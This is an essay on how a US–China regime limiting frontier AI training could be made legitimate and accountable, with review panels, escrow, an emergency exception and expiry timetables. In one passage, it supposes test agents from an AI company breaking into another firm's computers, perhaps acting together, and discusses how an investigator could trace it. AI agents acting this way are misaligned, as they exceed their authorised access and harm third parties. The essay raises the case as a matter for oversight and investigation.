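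An attack on an AI project would be harder to review than an attack on a weapons programme. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, people could at least look for the weapons. Buchanan and Keohane noted that nine months later the United States had arguably shown neither that the weapons existed nor that it had had good reason to think they did. Reviewers at a ruined data centre could count the chips, read any surviving logs and work out whether the run had exceeded the ceiling. But they could not test a model that nobody had finished training, so they could not establish whether it would have been dangerous. The powers should therefore base their accusations on facts that somebody can check afterwards.

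Penalties for states that wrongly opposed an attack would also work poorly, because if a government blocked action against a laboratory whose model then killed everyone, nobody would be left to review the decision. Reviewers would mostly catch unnecessary attacks, which might make the powers too reluctant to carry out necessary ones. The best remedy is to judge a decision by whether the evidence was reasonable at the time, which the 2004 proposal also asked reviewers to consider. A state that acted on good evidence and turned out to be wrong would still owe compensation but would not deserve punishment.

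*Toward a Drone Accountability Regime* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2015) proposes something more modest, an informal arrangement of states and private groups that might later lead to a formal one. Governments would specify in advance how they decide on all drone strikes and publicly justify particular strikes afterwards. An independent Ombudsperson would have broad authority to investigate possible abuses and publicise them. Where possible, voters would then press their own governments to comply.

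Washington and Beijing might accept something like this sooner than they would accept binding review. Its weakness is that publicity affects the two governments differently. American newspapers and members of Congress could press their government over a botched sabotage operation, but Chinese citizens might never hear of one. If the powers worked together, they could leave the most objectionable operations to the government whose public was less able to object.

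### Blacklists and nuclear inspectors

The UN's terrorism blacklist shows how courts can force a secretive institution to explain itself. In October 2001 a Security Council committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as a supporter of Osama bin Laden, and the European Union froze his assets. Nobody told him what the evidence was. In 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the freeze because he had no chance to answer the accusation, but gave the EU three months to correct the fault. The EU sent him a short summary of the reasons and kept the freeze in place, so he sued again and eventually won.

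The court's final judgment, in 2013, accepted that governments could have good reasons not to show Kadi the evidence, but it required them to show the court enough to support at least one of their allegations. The judges would decide whether the secrecy was necessary and how much weight to give evidence that he had been unable to answer. An AI regime could use the same rule, which would stop the coalition from winning a case simply by declaring its file secret.

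Under pressure from such cases, the Security Council created an Ombudsperson in 2009 for people on the Al-Qaida list. Since 2011, her recommendation to remove a name has taken effect after 60 days unless the committee unanimously rejects it or a member takes the matter to the full Council. One government's objection in the committee can therefore no longer keep someone on the list. But she depends on governments to share their classified evidence with her, and people on most of the Council's other sanctions lists have a much weaker procedure.

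Kadi's success depended on where his money was. The Security Council needed European banks to enforce its blacklist, so a European court could weaken the blacklist by excusing them. An Indonesian court would have no similar leverage over an American cyberattack.

At the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), inspectors gather the facts and a board of governments decides what to do about them. The inspectors protect commercial secrets, but the board must report a country that breaks its safeguards obligations to all member states, the Security Council and the General Assembly. The IAEA can also check intelligence it receives from governments. In early 2003 the United States gave it documents that appeared to show Iraq trying to buy uranium from Niger. On March 7 Mohamed ElBaradei, the agency's director general, told the Security Council that they were not authentic.

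Independent review succeeded when the International Atomic Energy Agency examined secret evidence against Iraq and exposed a forgery. The United States invaded within two weeks anyway, so the consequences of the finding were not serious enough to stop it.

Iran's case shows how secrecy can also damage the inspectors' credibility. Other governments gave the International Atomic Energy Agency documents suggesting that Iran had studied how to build a warhead, but did not let the agency give Iran copies of all of them. Iran called the documents forgeries, and outsiders could not easily tell whether they were. In 2011 the agency published a long summary of the evidence. On June 12, 2025, its board found Iran in breach of its obligations, and Israel attacked the next day, though the board had not authorised any attack. An AI inspectorate would need to make clear that a finding against a country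 does not authorise anyone to bomb it, and would need some way to penalise a member that used a finding to justify an attack.

### One suspected project, from accusation to compensation

Suppose American intelligence officers believe that a company in Surabaya, Indonesia, has 1,000 H100 processors and is training a model above the ceiling. At full capacity, the cluster would reach 10²⁴ operations in less than twelve days, so a hearing that took a month would be too late unless the run stopped first. The precedents suggest a procedure like this:

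1. **Accusation.** The United States files its claim with a standing panel of judges and engineers. States inside and outside the coalition appoint the panel, and neither power can veto an appointment. The claim must be specific enough to check, for instance by giving the location and the number of chips. The United States also deposits its complete evidence with the panel and publishes a cryptographic hash of the file, which is a short code that would change if anybody altered a word. Nobody can then improve the evidence after the event.
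2. **Pause.** If the claim is credible, the panel asks the company to stop training and lets inspectors seal the machines. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour per chip, thirty idle days would cost about $1.4 million, which the coalition would repay if the accusation proved false.
3. **Hearing.** Within those thirty days, the company receives the accusation and a summary of the evidence. An independent advocate with security clearance reads the rest and argues on the company's behalf. The company can answer by opening its logs. A developer that had broken the ceiling for a harmless purpose could apply for permission to continue.
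4. **Action.** If the company loses and keeps training, the panel decides which measures are permissible, beginning with the least harmful. Before destroying equipment, the United States must place its value in escrow, plus an amount to cover possible injuries. At the price Scher and colleagues give, 1,000 H100s would cost about $31 million.
5. **Review.** People who took no part in authorising the action visit the site, compare what they find with the deposited file, and publish their conclusions. These take effect unless every member of the coalition and the panel votes to reject them.
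6. **Compensation and penalties.** If the United States was wrong, the company and anyone injured receive money from the escrow account. If it also acted on poor evidence, it loses the right to take Protective Actions on its own initiative for five years.

The last penalty matters because $31 million would mean a great deal to the company and almost nothing to the American government. It borrows from the 2004 proposal, which would severely limit an occupying power's ability to make decisions if reviewers found that it had acted unjustifiably.

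Secret sabotage does not fit this procedure, because the company cannot attend a hearing about an operation it must not know about. The panel's cleared members could approve the operation beforehand, with the advocate opposing it, and the coalition could tell the company within, say, sixty days, which would also let it withdraw the corrupted model. But sabotage would still deny the company the chance to show that the accusation was mistaken, so an accountable regime would have to use sabotage much less often than open inspection.

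Indonesia may not have agreed to any of this. A fair hearing can establish that the company broke the ceiling without establishing that the ceiling binds it. The procedure would still protect the company better than the MIRI draft does, under which the two governments that could order an attack would also review it. Indonesia could use the same panel to accuse a laboratory in California in an equal-limits regime, but not in an exempt-powers regime, where the laboratory would not be breaking any rule.

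### Who would watch, and who could punish

The 2006 standard requires independent monitors whose interests are not too close to the institution's. Buchanan and Keohane call these monitors external epistemic actors. A few groups already do this kind of work on AI. Epoch AI estimates how much computation went into models whose developers do not disclose it. AISI tests models for dangerous abilities, but it belongs to the British government, so it would not be independent if Britain joined the regime.

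METR, an American nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, could also investigate incidents. For example, if an American AI company were testing the hacking ability of its agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) and some of them broke into another firm's computers, METR could try to learn how this happened and whether the agents were acting together.

The victim could see that somebody had attacked it, but the agents' messages and reasoning would be in the records of the company that ran the test. An investigator therefore needs both independence from the company and access to its records. A regime could give investigators a legal right to see its files, so their access would not depend on its goodwill. A deliberate attack by two governments trying to hide their involvement would be much harder to investigate.

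METR can publish findings but cannot fine anybody. Buchanan and Keohane accept this division of work because they think independent groups are best at monitoring and legislatures are better at imposing penalties. That could work for the company in this example, which has to obey American law. But if American agents wrecked a laboratory in Surabaya, the Indonesian parliament would have no power over them, and Congress might approve of what they had done.

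Bodies other than legislatures can also hold an institution accountable. *The Concept of Accountability in World Politics and the Use of Force* describes eight mechanisms of accountability found in democratic societies, not all of them democratic in themselves. Courts can refuse to enforce an institution's decisions, as in Kadi's case, and partners can refuse to pay. Buchanan and Keohane observed in 2004 that other countries had paid about 80 per cent of the cost of the 1991 Gulf War, which the Security Council had approved, while the United States was paying more than 80 per cent of the cost of the 2003 invasion, which the Council had not approved. The American government evidently thought the invasion worth the extra cost.

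An AI regime would need other countries' help even more than the United States needed it in Iraq, because much of the chip industry is outside the two powers. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of those chips. The regime could not easily track new chips without these companies' help. The Dutch government could therefore refuse to cooperate until the regime accepted independent review, and suspend its help if the two powers ignored the reviewers.

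The Netherlands and Taiwan could put real pressure on the regime by suspending cooperation on chip-making, but relying on them would repeat the World Bank's problem in a new form. They would presumably hold the regime to account for the things that mattered to them, and Kenya would have to persuade them to care about its hospitals. To reduce this dependence, the chip-making countries could agree beforehand to suspend cooperation whenever the panel found a serious violation, whoever the victim was. They would then be enforcing the panel's judgement instead of their own preferences, as long as they kept the promise even when it hurt their exports.

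### Whether information is the problem

Karlsson Schaffer doubts that openness can do as much as Buchanan and Keohane expect. He argues that they mistake political disagreement for a lack of knowledge, and he makes the same objection to their idea of accountability. He sees accountability as antagonistic. People disagree, and those who find the officials' explanation unsatisfactory need the power to punish them, since information helps only if they have that power.

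He also points out that opening the terms of accountability to debate raises further questions about who may join the debate and who decides when it ends. Suppose Kenya's health ministry argues for a place on the panel and the United States argues against it, though both have read the same documents. Someone still has to decide, and until then the existing terms, which the great powers wrote, remain in force, so the powers would benefit from endless deliberation.

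Buchanan and Keohane can fairly reply that their definition of accountability already includes the ability to impose penalties, and that they expect legislatures to provide it. Their 2004 proposal went further, with escrowed money and penalties that a great power could not veto. Some disputes about an AI regime would be about facts. If the Americans thought the company in Surabaya was training a model when it was only serving customers, the company's logs could end the dispute. Karlsson Schaffer is right about the disputes that would remain, such as whether the company should need anyone's permission.

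Chong Un Choe, a philosopher at Georgetown University, thinks procedure is what is missing. *Just International Normative Structure* (Choe 2012) compares a poor American borrowing from a local bank with a poor country borrowing from the World Bank. Laws against predatory lending and discrimination, enforced by regulators, protect the American. The country has no comparable protection, although far more people may suffer if the loan goes badly.

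Choe criticizes the 2006 standard on two grounds. Its conditions describe a well-run institution but do not clearly separate legitimate institutions from illegitimate ones. It also calls for accountability and transparency without requiring fair dealing or impartial review, or providing the means to enforce its own conditions. Choe's alternative is based on due process and formal equality (treating similar cases alike). Under it, an institution is legitimate only if it substantially complies with a set of laws and institutions that protect basic rights, including these procedural ones, and is in good standing, which depends on its record, reputation and relationships.

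A regime that exempts the great powers from its limits would fail the test of formal equality whenever it stopped a laboratory in Surabaya but not an equally careful one in California. A regime that sets the same limits for everyone could pass this test in its written rules, and its review panel could check whether it also passed in practice.

The good-standing requirement helps outsiders less, because great powers have plenty of reputation and long-standing relationships. Choe also leaves the model rules for later work, so the proposal does not yet supply the mechanisms that the 2006 standard lacks. Buchanan and Keohane could add that no single set of rules would suit both a trade court and a body that finds hidden chips.

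Still, Choe's emphasis on impartial review seems right for a regime that uses force. Openness may improve the regime over many years, through researchers, newspapers and legislatures, but the company in Surabaya needs somebody to hear its case within thirty days, before anyone destroys its machines.

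## Whether an emergency can excuse failing some conditions

A government that expected superintelligence within a year might object that it had no time to set up panels, hearings and escrow accounts. Buchanan and Keohane leave some room for this objection. In extraordinary circumstances, they think, people might reasonably regard an institution as legitimate although it failed one or two of the three substantive conditions. This might be so if:

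- no alternative institution is feasible and accessible,
- the situation without any institution would be sufficiently grim, and
- there is reason to believe that the institution has the resources and the political will to correct the fault.

In practice, the emergency exception covers only failures of integrity and moral acceptability. It doesn't mention openness, and the consent of democracies has separate exceptions. It also helps very little with comparative benefit, because an institution with no feasible rival can fail that condition only by achieving almost nothing, and an emergency gives nobody a reason to obey an institution that achieves nothing.

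### The emergency argument for an AI regime

A defender of a great-power regime could argue as follows:

1. Without a regime, somebody may soon build superintelligence that nobody can control, and it could kill everyone.
2. Only the United States and China can prevent this in time.
3. They have the means and the will to correct whatever is wrong with their regime.
4. So the regime has the right to rule now, even if it breaks some of its own rules or wrongs some people.

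If the danger is real, it is certainly grim enough for the emergency exception. Scher and colleagues consider a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable, and note that governments impose strict precautions against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. But the exception is worth invoking only if the regime removes much of the danger, and in the invented figures used earlier, an exempt-powers regime left nine of the ten points of risk in place.

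Sincere leaders can also misjudge a danger. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recalls that John F. Kennedy reportedly saw at least a one-in-three chance that the Cuban missile crisis would end in nuclear war. The following year, Kennedy had his negotiator in Moscow sound out Nikita Khrushchev about stopping China's nuclear programme. Khrushchev wasn't interested, China tested a bomb in 1964, and the disaster Kennedy feared has not happened. His fear was reasonable, but it would have been a poor basis for a permanent right to decide which countries could have reactors.

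An emergency also has to be close, and it excuses only the failures that a lack of time makes unavoidable. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median dates for AI automating its own development range from 2028 to 2033. If the danger is three years away, the powers can fairly say they don't have time for a hundred parliaments to ratify a treaty, but they do have time for a thirty-day hearing.

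A regime that exempts the great powers from its own limits can't excuse failing some legitimacy conditions by claiming that nothing else is feasible, because those powers could limit themselves whenever they chose, and their own refusal shouldn't count as an obstacle. A regime that holds the great powers to the same limits as everyone else can make the claim more plausibly for its first few years, while other states negotiate a more inclusive regime.

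The claim about correcting faults is the hardest to establish. The powers could easily afford to compensate victims and train inspectors, but that doesn't show they would be willing to. Some faults would also be part of the regime's method. If it relied mainly on secretly corrupting foreign training runs, for example, it could not correct that fault without giving up the method. A new regime has no record of correcting faults, so outsiders would have to judge its willingness by what its founders had committed to and what they would lose by breaking those commitments.

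### Which failures a good cause can outweigh

Buchanan and Keohane think people might be justified in regarding an institution that lacked integrity as legitimate if it provided important protections for basic human rights and the alternatives were even less acceptable. But they think a body that abused human rights could not overcome the presumption against its legitimacy merely by being good at gradually liberalising trade.

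If an agency vaccinates children during a civil war but gives its best jobs to ministers' nephews, against its own rules, closing it would still cost lives. Parents therefore have reason to bring their children, and donors have reason to keep funding it while they demand reform. A trade body that uses forced labour to build its ports does not make up for that abuse by lowering the price of shoes.

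The examples suggest that a benefit can outweigh a failure only if the benefit matters at least as much as what the failure damages. This leaves out the case that a defender of the AI regime cares about most, in which basic rights are at stake on both sides. The defender could say that eight billion lives outweigh the rights of a few hundred researchers.

It is hard to argue that an emergency excuses failing minimal moral acceptability if the institution must still be willing and able to correct its faults. An institution fails minimal moral acceptability only if it persists in serious injustice, and one that is willing and able to stop would persist only if stopping takes time. A coalition might discover that its sanctions were keeping insulin out of a country, and need two months to write an exemption and find a shipping company willing to use it. But it could end a policy of kidnapping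 engineers with a single order, so if the kidnappings continued, it couldn't claim to be working on the problem.

Failures of integrity fit the exception much better. If half the inspectors took bribes, replacing them might take years even with everyone's support. An emergency could therefore temporarily excuse uneven enforcement, missing procedures and slow compensation. If killing one particular researcher were ever the only way to save everyone, the killing might be justified as a single act of prevention, but it would not give the killers a right to rule.

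### Metacoordination

Buchanan and Keohane do not say who decides whether a situation is grim enough. Buchanan's later work, especially *The Heart of Human Rights* (2013), suggests an approach that Maffettone and Ulas develop further in *Legitimacy, Metacoordination and Context-Dependence* (2019).

The 2006 argument began from the difficulty that people have to agree on which institutions to support, which Buchanan calls the metacoordination problem. He thinks judgements of legitimacy exist to solve it, and that people solve it by converging in public on the standards an institution must meet. The philosopher's job is mainly to say what would make that process morally defensible.

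On this view, the American government cannot establish by itself that an emergency excuses failing a condition, however good its arguments are. The people concerned would have to come to agree that it does. Adams warns that legitimacy should cover only what institutions need to function, not "what they simply claim they need".

Maffettone and Ulas see two gaps in Buchanan's account. It doesn't specify who takes part in the process, which could be every adult, only governments, or a mix that includes campaign groups. It also doesn't specify the moral limits on how participants reach agreement. Maffettone and Ulas describe a range from a demanding "liberal" end, where participants exchange moral reasons as equals and aim at consensus, to a "realist" end, where it may be enough that most people go along with the institution and nobody seriously challenges it.

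Maffettone and Ulas set two minimum requirements that apply everywhere. The institution must respect basic human rights, and acceptance doesn't count if the institution's own power produced it. Their view is therefore stricter than the 2006 standard, whose wording leaves open whether an emergency could excuse rights violations. Beyond these minimums, they think the process should depend on circumstances, including how urgent the situation is, whether the institution already exists, and how many people are motivated to take part.

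### Urgency and the SARS outbreak

Their example of urgency is the SARS epidemic of 2003. For the first time, the World Health Organization (WHO) publicly criticised governments that ignored its guidelines. It also warned travellers away from affected parts of China, Hong Kong and Canada, although nobody had given it the power to issue such warnings. The outbreak ended with fewer than 1,000 deaths. In 2005 the member states wrote emergency powers into the International Health Regulations.

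Maffettone and Ulas argue that the WHO's extension of its powers was legitimate before 2005. Governments recognised the danger, wanted the epidemic stopped, and could see what the WHO was trying to do, so their compliance amounted to agreement. A long formal process might have made things worse. If evidence had emerged that the WHO discriminated against some group, people would have had reason to hold a fuller process afterwards and perhaps to reverse the judgement.

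This reasoning depends on people recognising the emergency. Maffettone and Ulas contrast SARS with climate change, where the science is settled but politicians still dispute how serious the problem is, so nobody can read silence as agreement. The case for tacit agreement is even weaker for superintelligence, because the experts disagree as well. A disaster that everyone could see might change this, but at present a great-power regime could not claim that the world had tacitly accepted it.

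The four reasons Maffettone and Ulas give for thinking that the SARS emergency was not a pretext would also apply poorly to the regime. Scientists can measure the spread of a virus, but nobody has yet observed a superintelligence. The WHO is mainly a technical body and had little to gain, while the United States and China would gain a great deal commercially from stopping competitors. The WHO also lacks the kind of power over states that states have over their citizens, but the two powers could cut off a country's chips. And most governments had their own medical experts to consult, whereas few have people who can judge the most advanced AI models, and American and Chinese companies hold much of the evidence. The powers could strengthen their case by letting foreign scientists examine that evidence before declaring an emergency.

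The great powers also help to cause the danger. Maffettone and Ulas do not count acceptance towards legitimacy if it rests on a sense of crisis that an institution manufactured merely to extend its authority. This does not clearly exclude acceptance based on a real crisis that the powers created for other reasons, such as profit. Someone who causes an emergency by accident may still tell others how to stay safe, but they can expect that person to stop making it worse. An exempt-powers regime would let the powers continue the AI development that contributes to the danger.

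### When the powers choose who takes part

If the United States and China declared the emergency and then judged, through the MIRI draft's Executive Council, whether the world had accepted it, the public process would be only an agreement between two governments.

Maffettone and Ulas accept that a small group will often settle the standards for an obscure institution, such as the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks and which most people have never heard of. They think this is tolerable partly because the group's members can't choose its future members, and people whose interests it neglects may start paying attention and join in. This reasoning doesn't apply here, because the Council would choose its own future members and people couldn't react to neglect they didn't know about. If the coalition kept its sabotage secret so that nobody would object, the public's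 silence would not count as acceptance.

Timing makes this harder. Maffettone and Ulas think founders should usually consult widely before they create an institution, because they can still easily abandon the plan if people don't agree. Insisting on the same process afterwards could do more harm. In their example, the euro, several countries joined by a simple parliamentary majority, with no shared understanding of what the currency was for. They think the original decision needed a more inclusive process, but that holding referendums on leaving now would be wrong because they could set off a financial collapse.

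An AI regime would be new, which calls for wide consultation, but its founders would say it was urgent, which calls for speed. Maffettone and Ulas acknowledge that they have not worked out what to do when the factors conflict. One sensible response is to let urgency excuse a thin process only temporarily. The powers could start with limited authority and lose it if a fuller process didn't follow by a fixed date. Their legitimacy would be provisional, meaning outsiders would have reason to cooperate only while the powers were correcting named faults on schedule.

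### How a temporary exception becomes permanent

Without a fixed date, the founders would have an incentive to delay, since they could rush the regime into existence and later claim that reopening the question was too dangerous. Maffettone and Ulas concede that their approach creates this temptation, and compare it to insurance, which is worth having even though it makes some people careless. The temptation is particularly strong with AI because companies could stockpile chips during a halt and start a very large training run the day it ended.

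Organisations have often overstepped in a crisis. Kreuder-Sonnen (2019), in *International authority and the emergency problematique*, describes how the UN Security Council, the WHO and the European Union stretched the limits of their authority and infringed on others' rights. Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen, in *WHO decides on the exception?*, worry about an "emergency trap", in which having emergency powers makes it easier to resort to them again. One reason is that the organisation may get to decide what counts as an emergency.

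International organizations do not always keep the powers they gain in an emergency, however. E-International Relations' *International Organizations’ Emergency Powers* contrasts SARS, after which the WHO kept many of its new powers, with the swine flu pandemic, after which a backlash led to restrictions on its authority. The article attributes such differences to proportionality, roughly whether people come to see the measures as a reasonable response to the danger.

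That test would work badly for an AI halt. If the halt succeeded, there would be no catastrophe, but the same would be true if the danger had been imaginary. The absence of a catastrophe therefore couldn't settle whether the regime had saved the world or overreacted, and its supporters and critics would continue to disagree. So the regime's authority should lapse unless others renew it, without anyone having to prove that the emergency is over.

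A long emergency would also leave ordinary political questions unanswered. Völkerrechtsblog's *The limits of emergency mechanisms* (2014) accepts that such mechanisms are essential in crises like the Ebola outbreak, but argues that it is misleading to see crises only as emergencies, partly because crisis measures can't settle underlying questions of distribution. Halting a dangerous training run in Surabaya, for example, wouldn't settle how many chips Indonesian hospitals should get.

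### A timetable

Finke offers the most concrete published schedule for an agreement to limit AI. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties had not accepted any by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A party could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken.

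Finke also explains the drawbacks of a fixed end date. Developers would prepare to expand as soon as the limits expired, and lobbyists would know exactly when to apply pressure. A power that wanted to resume building could also reject every proposal until the limits ended. Scher and colleagues warn that a five-year pause might not be enough.

Expiry has already ended some valuable limits, including those of the New START treaty, which allowed only one extension of up to five years. It would be safer for the AI regime to have two separate rules on expiry. The great powers' limits on themselves would last until independent experts judged it safe to relax them, while their authority over non-members would expire unless other countries renewed it.

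The schedule below is an illustration, built on the assumption that the powers adopt equal limits.

| Time | What the powers must have done | What they may ask of non-members | If they miss the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Stopped their own training above the ceiling and published their evidence | Not to help anyone evade inspections in member states | The regime has no claim on outsiders |
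| 6 months | Opened their laboratories to foreign scientists | To report large training runs | The duty to report lapses |
| 12 months | Set up an independent review panel | To obey the ceiling | The ceiling binds only members |
| 2 years | Won a renewal vote among non-members | To obey for three more years | Authority over non-members ends |
| 5 years | Won ratification by two-thirds of all states, including most democracies | To obey under the permanent treaty | One extension of up to two years, if non-members agree; then authority over them ends |

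The duties grow in stages because legitimacy can give people a reason to comply or only a reason not to interfere. Asking Brazil not to smuggle chips into China requires less justification than telling it to shut down a laboratory.

Suppose the powers discovered a suspicious project in Indonesia in the third month. They could refuse it chips and ask for information, but could not claim that Indonesia was bound to obey the ceiling. If they had strong evidence of immediate danger, they would have to justify stopping that project as a separate case. The schedule carries some risk, which is bearable if Scher and colleagues are right that the next developer would need a couple of years to catch up, since the ceiling would apply after one year. If the danger is only a few months away, the schedule is too slow.

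In the vote after two years, powers that controlled the supply of chips could reward governments for voting yes, so the ballot should be secret. The most capable democracies should also have to approve separately, because otherwise many countries with nothing to lose might outvote the few that the regime restrained.

The costs of a refusal would be limited at first. At full capacity, Germany's Jupiter supercomputer could perform in about a month the computation that Epoch AI estimates went into GPT-5. That would recreate a kind of model people already use. Going much further would take a larger data centre, and Finke notes that the fastest plans for a gigawatt site take twelve months. The powers would therefore have some time to offer better terms.

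Non-members would have to keep the right to vote again. The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, after which a majority of its parties could choose between a fixed extension and an indefinite one. In 1995 the parties, nearly all states without nuclear weapons, extended it indefinitely. In return they received disarmament principles and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Since then, the five nuclear powers have not had to ask for another extension.

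### Whether the powers could bind themselves

Finke assumes that the signatories could not physically stop one another from building AI, so the main penalty for breaking the agreement would be damage to their reputations. They could also withdraw under the agreement's terms. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after giving six months' notice, and Russia could not prevent it.

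It is easier to arrange for authority to lapse than to arrange a punishment, because a lapse happens without anyone acting. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, Congress authorised military force without an expiry date, and presidents of both parties used the authorisation for two decades, including against groups that did not exist when it passed. Congress did put an expiry date on a power to collect business records. It extended that power several times, narrowed it in 2015 after the public learned that the government was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, and let it lapse in 2020. The expiry date forced legislators to vote again after they had learned about the abuse, though it had not prevented it.

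China's legislature would be much less likely to refuse its government an extension, so the regime could not rely on expiry dates in the two powers' own laws. Expiry dates would have more force in the laws of countries whose help the regime needs. The Dutch parliament could give inspectors two years' authority to track ASML's machines, and require a successful vote among non-members before renewing it. If Washington and Beijing ignored the result, the inspectors would lose their access.

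Even with a timetable for correcting the regime's faults, the two powers would keep their hackers and missiles and could go on attacking foreign projects after their authority had ended. But the timetable would make clear that they no longer had any right to demand obedience. It would also let outsiders test the powers' political will early, since governments that meant to correct the faults would lose little by accepting dates for doing so.
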